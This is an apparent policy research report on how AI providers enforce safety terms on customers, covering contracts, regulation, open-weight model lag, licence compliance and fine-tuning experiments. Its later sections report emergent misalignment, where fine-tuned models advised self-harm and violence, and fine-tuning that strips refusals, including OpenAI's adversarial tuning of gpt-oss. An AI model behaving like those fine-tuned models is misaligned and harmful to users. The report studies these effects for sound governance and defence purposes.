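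The two companies therefore signed a binding assurance agreement, which they drew up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Their announcement described it only in general terms, as a commitment to best practices for developing and using AI securely and responsibly. The following month, Smith told Reuters that G42 would have to establish who its customers were, and that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it would not depend on Emirati courts. A later phase might involve sending advanced chips and model weights to the Emirates, but the companies had not yet decided how to protect the weights.

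Unlike an ordinary usage policy, this deal gave Microsoft a seat on G42's board, a penalty it could impose without cutting G42 off, and a further phase it could withhold. G42 also wanted access to American technology that it couldn't easily replace. These conditions favoured leverage, but the US government held much of it, since it controlled exports of the most advanced chips. G42 had also said before the investment that it would phase out Chinese hardware, so that change can't be attributed entirely to Microsoft's contract.

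There is less evidence of what G42 has done since. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. METR found that G42's policy contained all nine elements it looked for, including security for model weights and conditions for halting development. However, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, G42 had joined an international commitment to publish such a policy. It may have written the policy because of that commitment, because of Microsoft, or both.

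Microsoft later reported that it had obtained US licences to ship advanced chips to its data centres in the Emirates. This suggests that US officials accepted the safeguards around those chips, but it is much weaker evidence that G42 checks its customers properly. No independent assessment of G42's compliance with the assurance agreement appears to be public.

### Security at outside hosts

When a provider places its weights in another company's data centre, the provider's security depends partly on the host's. METR found commitments on weight security in eleven of the twelve safety policies. These are mainly promises by developers about how they will protect models from theft, and such promises don't by themselves bind a cloud company.

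In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, Anthropic committed to documenting how models that required its stricter protections would meet the same standards in a partner's environment. The duty fell on Anthropic, which would then have to get whatever it needed from the partner. This is a plausible way for Anthropic to gain leverage over partners that host its models, but their actual obligations would be in private contracts.

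California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If a developer promises in its framework to protect its weights wherever they are stored, that promise is no longer purely voluntary. The developer therefore has more reason to turn away a host that refuses to meet the framework's standard, which makes its threat to withhold the model more credible.

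### Whether providers can enforce their terms

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), argue that many of these terms may be unenforceable in American courts. Their argument starts with copyright, which lets an owner license a work on conditions and sue for infringement if someone breaks them. But copyright protects human authorship, and Henderson and Lemley think that model weights, which an automated training process produces, mostly fall outside it, as do most outputs. If the provider owns no copyright in either, it may have nothing to license.

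The provider could still claim that the user broke a contract. But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, so the claim may not apply to someone who got the weights from a third party. Federal copyright law can also override contract claims that try to create something equivalent to copyright, and Henderson and Lemley see recent court decisions moving toward this view. They expect bans on building competing models to be harder to enforce than rules on responsible use, and they think laws against computer intrusion and circumventing technical locks give providers only limited help.

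They also point out that users regularly broke the terms, yet up to that time model creators had only suspended some accounts, and none had sought damages or a court order. This is suggestive, but there are other reasons not to sue. A lawsuit is slow, may reveal confidential information and could upset other customers. A provider that can close an account the same day may also see no point in suing.

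The standard contracts give providers another reason to prefer suspension. A small developer that pays OpenAI $50,000 a year would owe it at most about $50,000 for a careless breach, not counting third-party claims the developer must cover. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The harm from a careless medical app would also fall mainly on patients, so the provider might struggle to show a large loss of its own. Anthropic can seek a court order as well as damages, but it would first have to discover the breach.

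Suspension avoids most of these problems because the provider doesn't need a court to stop providing a service. Whether copyright protects the weights doesn't matter if they have never left the provider's machines. A customer that thinks the suspension is wrong has to start the dispute, and Anthropic's contract sends most disputes to arbitration. Henderson and Lemley's argument therefore weakens weight licences much more than it weakens the rules on hosted models. The argument still matters for hosted models after a user has left with a large set of outputs, because closing the account won't retrieve them.

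Henderson and Lemley see some good in weak enforcement, because broad terms can discourage honest research and competition and let a company create something close to a property right that the law has not granted. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute would also apply to people who never agreed to a provider's terms.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties according to what each company does with a model. The original developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits, whether or not the developer would have shared this voluntarily. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

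A company that modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, with duties that cover only its modification. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so it rarely makes a customer a provider. But even a small amount of fine-tuning can remove safeguards, so a dangerous modification can fall below the threshold.

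Other duties depend on the product. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants changes the chatbot's purpose and can become the legal provider of a high-risk system. Once the high-risk rules apply, the employer will need to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. A company that only uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs. The Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious.

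Several of these duties overlap with the providers' own policies. The Act may require an employer in Paris to arrange human oversight whether or not Anthropic does, while an employer in a place with no such law might arrange it only because Anthropic requires it.

### Regulating downstream developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) is mainly about the gap around fine-tuning. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model, for example by fine-tuning it or building software around it. Such a developer can make a model more dangerous by improving its abilities or weakening its safeguards, even by accident. The EU's AI Office had indicated that it expected very few downstream developers to fall under the rules for general-purpose models.

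The original developer can't handle this risk alone because it can't foresee every modification. Nor can the downstream developer, which knows what it changed but may lack the access or information to work out how the change affected the model. Williams and colleagues consider three responses.

A government could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to test a modified model for dangerous new abilities or report incidents. This would put the duty on the organisation that made the change. But downstream developers are numerous, varied and spread across the world, and compliance costs would burden small ones most. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit any such rules to developers likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

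Alternatively, a government could make the original developer responsible for limiting dangerous modifications, for example by adding safeguards or restricting what customers can change. This would involve far fewer companies, most of them with ample resources, and would effectively require providers to use some of their control over customers. However, providers might protect themselves by being too restrictive, and the regulator might be unable to act directly when their measures failed. Providers of open-weight models would have to do nearly everything before release.

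The lightest option is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing tort law applies to downstream developers. Guidance is quick to issue and leaves small companies free to experiment, but it might do little to stop developers who deliberately remove safeguards.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both groups and including downstream risks in any rules for original developers. They also recommend that governments monitor the downstream market and prepare targeted duties in case these measures aren't enough. This order makes sense if most dangerous modifications depend on a provider's cooperation, but it looks less convincing as capable open-weight models spread, because people can modify those without anyone's cooperation.

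The proposal does not cover companies that use an unmodified model for a specific purpose. Many of the duties in the usage policies apply to these companies, such as a hospital that uses a standard model to suggest treatments. Rules about modification would not make the hospital's doctors review those suggestions.

### From written duties to actual practice

None of these documents shows whether the hospital's doctors comply. A contract can show that Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer, but the reviewer may have thirty seconds for each case and approve everything. Even if the doctors complied fully, Anthropic's requirement might not be the reason, because the hospital's insurer or professional regulator may demand the same thing. A researcher would need to know how often reviewers change the model's recommendations, and whether the reviews began before or after Anthropic required them.

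## Surveys and measurements: dependence and compliance

Outsiders can rarely observe safety practices such as hospital doctors' review of a model's suggestions, so researchers have measured things that are easier to see. Figures on which models companies use and how quickly open-weight substitutes catch up help them estimate what a customer would lose if a provider cut off access. Public collections of models and code give some idea of whether people follow licence terms.

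### How many suppliers customers use

Many companies use more than one kind of model. In July 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reported that 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed models and 57% used open ones, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla's recurring report on open AI draws on a survey of about 1,400 developers. If both figures describe the same group of companies, at least 30% use both kinds, and a cut-off by one provider would affect only part of their work. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, also sees companies deciding workload by workload whether to pay for a closed model, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The code editor Cursor, for instance, has put its reliance on OpenAI at only 5%.

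A company with several models may still depend heavily on one provider. It could use an open-weight model to sort emails and Claude to write software, and the open-weight model might not be able to replace Claude. Adoption rates also don't show how often companies switch providers or what switching costs them. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Krikorian has described the report as partly advocacy. The higher figure for closed models is more believable because it doesn't help Mozilla's case.

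On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 had open weights. Yet closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on the site between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures that Tom's Hardware cites. The two figures are about a year apart, and closed models usually cost more for the same amount of text. Even so, developers paid more for closed models when they could easily have switched to cheaper ones, probably because the cheaper models were not good enough for some of their work.

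However, what customers pay is a poor measure of what they would lose without access, because the higher the price, the less they gain from buying. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually ready to switch, because the site exists to make switching easy.

Some customers deliberately reduce their dependence. Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, ran its own software, unchanged, with eight models in turn. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini scored the models on how many they could find of 15 security flaws that the maintainers of an open-source web application had already fixed. They concluded that open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones, but narrowly.

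One small application can't settle that question. They ran the test because they worried that export controls could cut them off from frontier models, and that hidden safeguards could make a model fail at legitimate security work without warning. The hold-up problem predicts this kind of self-protection, and here a provider's safety measures helped to prompt it.

### How far open-weight models lag

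An open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded is the most dependable substitute because no provider can withdraw it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model at the time was not clearly better. The lag is the time between the two dates.

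The result depends on what counts as clearly better. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5. By those scores alone, Kimi was at least five months behind. But the scores are uncertain, so Epoch repeatedly resampled the test results and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

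Other estimates are close to Epoch's. Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Two years earlier, Epoch had estimated lags of 5 to 22 months depending on the task, as Özcan and colleagues note.

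The true gap may be wider. Epoch points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. It also notes that closed developers don't always release their strongest models, though this matters little to customers, who can't buy unreleased models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The post also suggests that private tests may overstate the gap, because people who want to keep their test questions private may run open-weight models through outside hosts, which may serve degraded versions.

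An average across many subjects can also hide a longer lag in dangerous skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the first estimate for cyberattacks from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and finds a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

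The lower figure comes from 70 short security tasks, which range from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one from five months before it. AISI also tested the models on longer attacks on simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier when it came out.

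AISI gives the network results less weight because it ran fewer of these tests, and the networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, when the newer GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model.

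A lag in months is a poor guide to the gap in ability between models, because progress is uneven. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An open-weight model that matched the frontier of February could therefore be much weaker than the frontier of April. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A security company that is cut off from a frontier model could thus lose a great deal of cyber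 capability even though the substitute is only months behind.

Many customers also couldn't run the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, themselves. It takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's setup for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. A hospital that must keep patients' data on its own server therefore faces a larger drop in capability than the four-month estimate suggests.

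Other customers can rent an open-weight model from a cloud host, often cheaply. In AISI's tests, one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus, against an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' listed prices. These savings reduce what a customer loses if its provider cuts it off. But a customer that rents the model still depends on a supplier, which could set its own conditions.

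### What a lag of months is worth

The earlier example of the app developer shows how these lags could affect leverage. The developer earns 5 more a year with the provider's model than with the substitute, switching would cost it 3, and it has a 0.5 chance of losing access if it drops a safety practice. Suppose the substitute is an open-weight model.

| What the developer needs | Loss in the first year after a cut-off | Limit on the practice's cost |
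|---|---|---|
| An ability that open-weight models already have | 3 | 1.5 |
| Today's best ability, which open-weight models will reach in 4 months | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Today's best ability, which open-weight models will reach in 7 months | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| The newest model at all times | 8 | 4 |

An open-weight model may already be good enough for a developer whose app answers simple customer questions, so that developer would lose only the cost of switching. A developer that needs today's best ability loses four months of extra earnings, or 1.7, and then catches up. A developer that competes on having the newest model never catches up, because the frontier moves on while the substitute improves, so it loses the full 5 every year.

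Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If they are right, more customers belong in the first row of the table, where the provider can ask for the least.

Most customers that lose one closed provider can also turn to another. In Epoch's data from May, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6 and Anthropic's 156.2, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. A customer cut off by OpenAI could move to a Google model scoring about 3 points lower, and would lose about 8 points only if it had to use Kimi. The lag of open-weight models therefore matters most when every closed provider demands the same practice or refuses the same customer. A provider acting alone usually has less leverage than the four-month figure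 suggests.

The lag also limits how long a provider can prevent misuse by withholding a model. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If a provider offers a powerful cyber model only to companies that improve their security, those companies may be able to get a similar ability elsewhere, without that condition, four to seven months later.

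### What happens to licence terms

The compliance condition predicts that users will ignore any term they find very burdensome if the provider can neither see how they use its model nor take the model back. Public repositories allow a partial test of this prediction.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the licences of models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, with the licences of software that uses them on GitHub, where developers publish software. The researchers chose 9,112 popular models, searched GitHub for Python code that named them, and checked that the code ran the model instead of just mentioning it. Using a set of rules about which licences are compatible, they classed 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a piece of software as conflicts. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for AI, often with limits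 on use, while the software had a permissive licence without them.

This figure depends heavily on the rules used to identify conflicts. When Jewitt and colleagues applied an earlier study's rules to the same links, the share of conflicts fell to 1.1%, and with the European Commission's rules it was 3.2%. They say the older rules miss the restrictions in AI licences, which is probably true.

Their rules may be too strict for many of these cases, though, because they require software to include the model's original licence terms. A program can contain just the model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it. The program's author has probably not redistributed the model in that case, so leaving out the licence may not break any term.

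Jewitt and colleagues also found that 86.4% of the conflicts would disappear if the developers chose a compatible licence for their software. Most of the conflicts seem more likely to result from carelessness than from deliberate attempts to escape the restrictions. Breaking a licence term is also different from acting unsafely. A careful medical project might forget to include the model's licence, and a developer building a harassment tool might still include it.

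Licences also change when people alter a model and publish the new version. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which were derived from which. Among 320,065 pairs of original and altered models with recorded licences, the licence differed in 15%. Most changes were from restrictive licences to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires people to pass on its terms and forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. When an altered Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT.

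The 15% is not a violation rate, because some changes may have been lawful and the licence labels are only what people entered when they uploaded their models. The total also includes models that started under permissive licences and had no restrictions to lose, so the rate for models with restrictive licences could be well above 15%. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. That explanation fits the theory, though the data cover only what developers did, not their reasons.

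They also compared the models' documentation, where later users can find warnings about a model's risks. The documentation for an altered model was on average about half as long as the original's, and about 30% of altered models had text marked as automatically generated. Useful warnings may be lost when a model is altered, but length is only a rough sign of what the documentation covers.

Many open-weight models have no usage policy to comply with. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 models with the most downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026, looking for safety terms, a usage policy and a licence. Although 85% had an explicit licence, only 21.2% had a usage policy.

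The low figure partly reflects how Chae and colleagues counted. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but they didn't count it because the models' documentation and licences don't mention it. Counting it would raise the share to about 40%. Excluding it makes sense if the aim is to measure what users are likely to see. The sample also includes older models, such as Meta's OPT series, so it describes what people download more than what frontier developers now do.

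Chae and colleagues doubt that many existing policies bind anyone. Someone can download a model without agreeing to a policy, or even seeing it, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. A policy can also conflict with the licence. Apache 2.0 gives users broad rights to use and pass on a model, which leaves little legal room for a separate document that forbids some uses. Policies written into the licence, like Meta's for Llama, avoid this conflict.

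The best-known alleged licence breach is the Chinese military's use of Meta's models, which Özcan and colleagues mention. One allegation can't show how common such breaches are, but this one involves a user with strong reasons to want the model and little reason to fear a lawsuit, and licences are weakest against such users.

### What a host can detect

A provider that hosts its model has a better chance of finding breaches, but it still has to look for them and act. OpenAI runs a store for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found several chatbots there under the search term "girlfriend", although OpenAI banned custom GPTs meant for romantic companionship. Finding them didn't require access to logs, and OpenAI controlled the model, the accounts and the store, so the problem was probably weak checking or slow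 enforcement. The example is old, and a single search can't show what share of the store broke the rules.

A provider could check more products by using one model to question them and another to judge the answers, but the judging is difficult. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tests recreated company chatbots on questions that involve several company rules at once. Even strong human annotators found the answers hard to judge, and the estimated error rate depended on which family of models did the judging. Such an audit, like usage logs, would miss most of the safety practices relevant to this report.

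In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own monitoring had found large-scale distillation of its models through fraudulent accounts. This suggests that a provider can detect some organised breaches even when the people behind them try to hide.

This doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how much distillation Anthropic missed. The company also had a strong commercial reason to look for distillation, which helps its rivals. It has less to gain from finding that a customer's app doesn't check users' ages, and may put less effort into looking.

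Detection also gives a provider little leverage over people who use fraudulent accounts, because they lose little when an account is closed and can try to open another. An established customer with a product built around Claude would lose much more if its account were closed.

None of these studies compares similar companies with and without a provider's safety conditions, so none can show that the conditions changed companies' behaviour. Researchers could test for such an effect using Anthropic's wider rule on human review, effective from 12 November 2026. They could record how often employers that rank job applicants with Claude overrule the model before and after that date, and do the same for similar employers that use an open-weight model with no such rule. If the rate rose only among the employers using Claude, and no new law or change to the model explained the difference, Anthropic's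 rule would be the likely cause.

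## Experiments: which safeguards survive fine-tuning and transfer of weights

A provider can't easily see whether a customer's staff review a model's recommendations, but researchers can measure what happens to the model when someone alters it. Their experiments test how much technical control the provider keeps, but not what customers do to prevent harm, which may include adding their own safeguards.

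When the provider hosts fine-tuning, it can still check the altered model and withdraw it. Once the customer has the weights, only the safeguards built into the model remain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls the freedom to modify a model the defining challenge for open-weight safety.

| Safeguard | After hosted fine-tuning | After transfer of the weights |
|---|---|---|
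| Filters around the model | The provider keeps running them | Only the recipient can run them |
| Trained-in refusals | May weaken, but the provider can test for this | May weaken or disappear without the provider knowing |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Stays out unless the customer's data puts it back, which screening may catch | Stays out until someone trains the model on it |

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its trained-in safeguards or damage them by accident.

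### Losing safety by accident

Most customers fine-tune a model to make it better at their own work. In an experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two versions of Llama 3 initially complied with none of the harmful requests in a test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, they complied with 86% and 60%. The models' other abilities declined much less, so a customer that tested only its model's performance on its own work could easily miss the change.

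Screening the training data may not help either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxic-text detectors can catch openly harmful examples but not harmless ones. To find the damage that harmless examples cause, the provider has to test the altered model.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects far removed from the fine-tuning data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick cash.

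The misalignment rate depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with a broader test of 240 prompts. They compared each model trained on flawed code with a copy trained on secure code, to control for the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one.

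The GPT-4o result came from OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, which OpenAI is now closing. As the host, OpenAI could have rejected the flawed code, but the job evidently ran.

Other replications have produced conflicting results on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found a stronger effect in larger models, but Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and found no clear link to size. On their scale from 0 (no change in behaviour) to 1 (the worst possible result), average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score.

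The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the link to size depends on models with more than 200 billion parameters and Domingues and colleagues tested none above 70 billion. The training data also makes a large difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of flawed code, all 12 models they tested became misaligned. However, their test questions were about harm and safety, so they overlapped with what the models had just learned.

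*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reproduced the effect, but found that seemingly minor properties of the training data could change the result.

Researchers mostly produce emergent misalignment with deliberately bad data, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer would encounter it. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no change. A company that fine-tuned a coding assistant on its own insecure code might encounter emergent misalignment, while one with clean data probably has more reason to worry about weakened refusals.

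Customers may be able to reduce the risk by training less. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven cases where training on flawed code caused misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of its task before the misalignment appeared, so they could stop in time. OpenAI's service didn't let them stop training GPT-4o partway, but training it more slowly removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of its task performance. When the training data was medical advice, stopping early enough to avoid misalignment always left more than a tenth of the task unlearned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules, and none clearly gave better behaviour for the same task success.

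A short test can also mislead a provider that tests altered models before customers deploy them, as Microsoft has done. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on flawed code gave almost no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, yet they had become more discriminatory. Some remedies make testing harder. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three remedies reduced misalignment, but some misalignment remained that appeared only in particular contexts, including entirely harmless ones.

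### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse a question doesn't remove the information needed to answer it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it was never trained on dangerous material.

Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For one model, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. For another, they used a second program to put the harmless ones back during the last phase of training. This two-step filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

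To measure how long the protection lasted, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models' protection lasted all 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as protection added only after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid the protection added after training but did not affect the filtered models. A hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model would therefore be unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

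O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much against a determined attacker. Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. The researchers think good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power. Their test questions and training text, a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to create.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models used it. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as abusiveness, so it would do little to make a companion app safer for children. The experiments used models that were small by commercial standards and tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions.

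Filtering proved less durable in a later paper. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to about one billion parameters. At the largest size, fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical text undid the filtering, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens.

Glarou and Jaggi measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested models with questions about a narrow area of biology. Medicine is a much broader subject, and Glarou and Jaggi's models were smaller. Even so, the gap between their results is a good reason not to assume that the 300-million-token figure applies to filtered models in general.

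Glarou and Jaggi made the protection last longer by adjusting the model every 50 steps during the original training to make it worse at predicting medical text. Undoing the protection then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method may work better in larger models. But on medical exam questions, it ended up no better than a finer kind of filtering that removes individual words instead of whole documents.

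Researchers are also filtering the training data of protein models, which developers usually release with open weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that leaving out viral proteins made models worse at modelling those proteins without harming their performance on others. The effect was stronger in larger models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but adds that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. A developer therefore can't be sure it has removed the right documents.

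Filtering could make the supplied model less dangerous, so the provider would need less influence over the customer to offset the added harm. In the earlier hypothetical example, the stronger model added 3 units of expected harm and cheap safety measures prevented only 2. If filtering held the increase to 1 unit, the same measures would prevent more harm than the model added.

For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can reach. A vaccine laboratory that needed the database would first have to satisfy the provider, perhaps by showing who could use it and how it checked their work. This would give the provider leverage over the customers whose safety practices matter most, while everyone else used the filtered model. This approach would work less well with open weights, because users could connect the model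 to their own database.

### OpenAI's test before releasing weights

In 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) measured what malicious users could get the larger model to do. Testing how often it refused harmful requests would have been of little use for the decision, since users could change that behaviour.

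They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking and to stop refusing requests, after which it refused almost none.

The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both biology and hacking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 once, by a single point, and scored lower on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran further tests and found the two about equal. In those tests, gpt-oss also scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that was already available. The altered model scored below o3 on the hacking tests, and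 neither could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available to attackers but wouldn't advance them much. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to release the weights.

OpenAI was judging its own product, so SecureBio's tests are valuable. The comparison with other open-weight models may overstate the danger of gpt-oss, since Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same hostile training. But they may also have underestimated what an attacker could do, because they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools. People who downloaded gpt-oss can also try better methods as researchers invent them. Newer open-weight models such as Kimi K3 would need their own tests.

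Wallace and colleagues recognise another weakness in comparing a new model only with existing open-weight ones. Each release might add little, but a series of them could still make dangerous abilities widely available. The same comparison could lead a provider to supply weights to a careless customer because the customer already has a substitute nearly as good.

OpenAI had also halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability without that reduction, but the two did about equally well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document they had flagged. The two results are compatible, since a model can probably learn most of what it needs from half the material.

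### What recipients can do for themselves

A hospital with its own copy of a model could still use it more safely than a hospital with hosted access, by running its own filters, testing every altered version and refusing to deploy any that failed.

Some developers who build on open-weight models preserve safety better than others. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared models fine-tuned for medicine with the general models they came from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The study concludes that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety if developers design for it, and that they should test for safety every time.

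Better training methods may help safeguards survive fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes a training method to protect refusals, and reports that ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions lowered a small Llama model's refusal rate to between 62% and 67% on tests of harmful requests. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) tested another method on five models, using deliberately harmful training data. After standard training, the models complied with more than 96% of harmful requests, while the new method kept the compliance rate close to its starting level.

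A provider of hosted fine-tuning could use such methods on every job, whether or not its customers cared about safety. When weights are transferred, the recipient decides whether to use the methods. That decision is a safety practice that a provider might try to influence. None of these experiments tested whether a provider could influence it, because they compared models and training methods rather than organisations with and without a provider's conditions.

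## Companies threatened with losing access: case reports

When a provider publicly threatens to cut off a named customer, outsiders can sometimes see how the customer responds. OpenAI threatened a code-editor company in 2026 and suspended a toy maker in 2025. Anthropic restricted access for another code-editor company in 2025 and then for OpenAI, mainly because of competition.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

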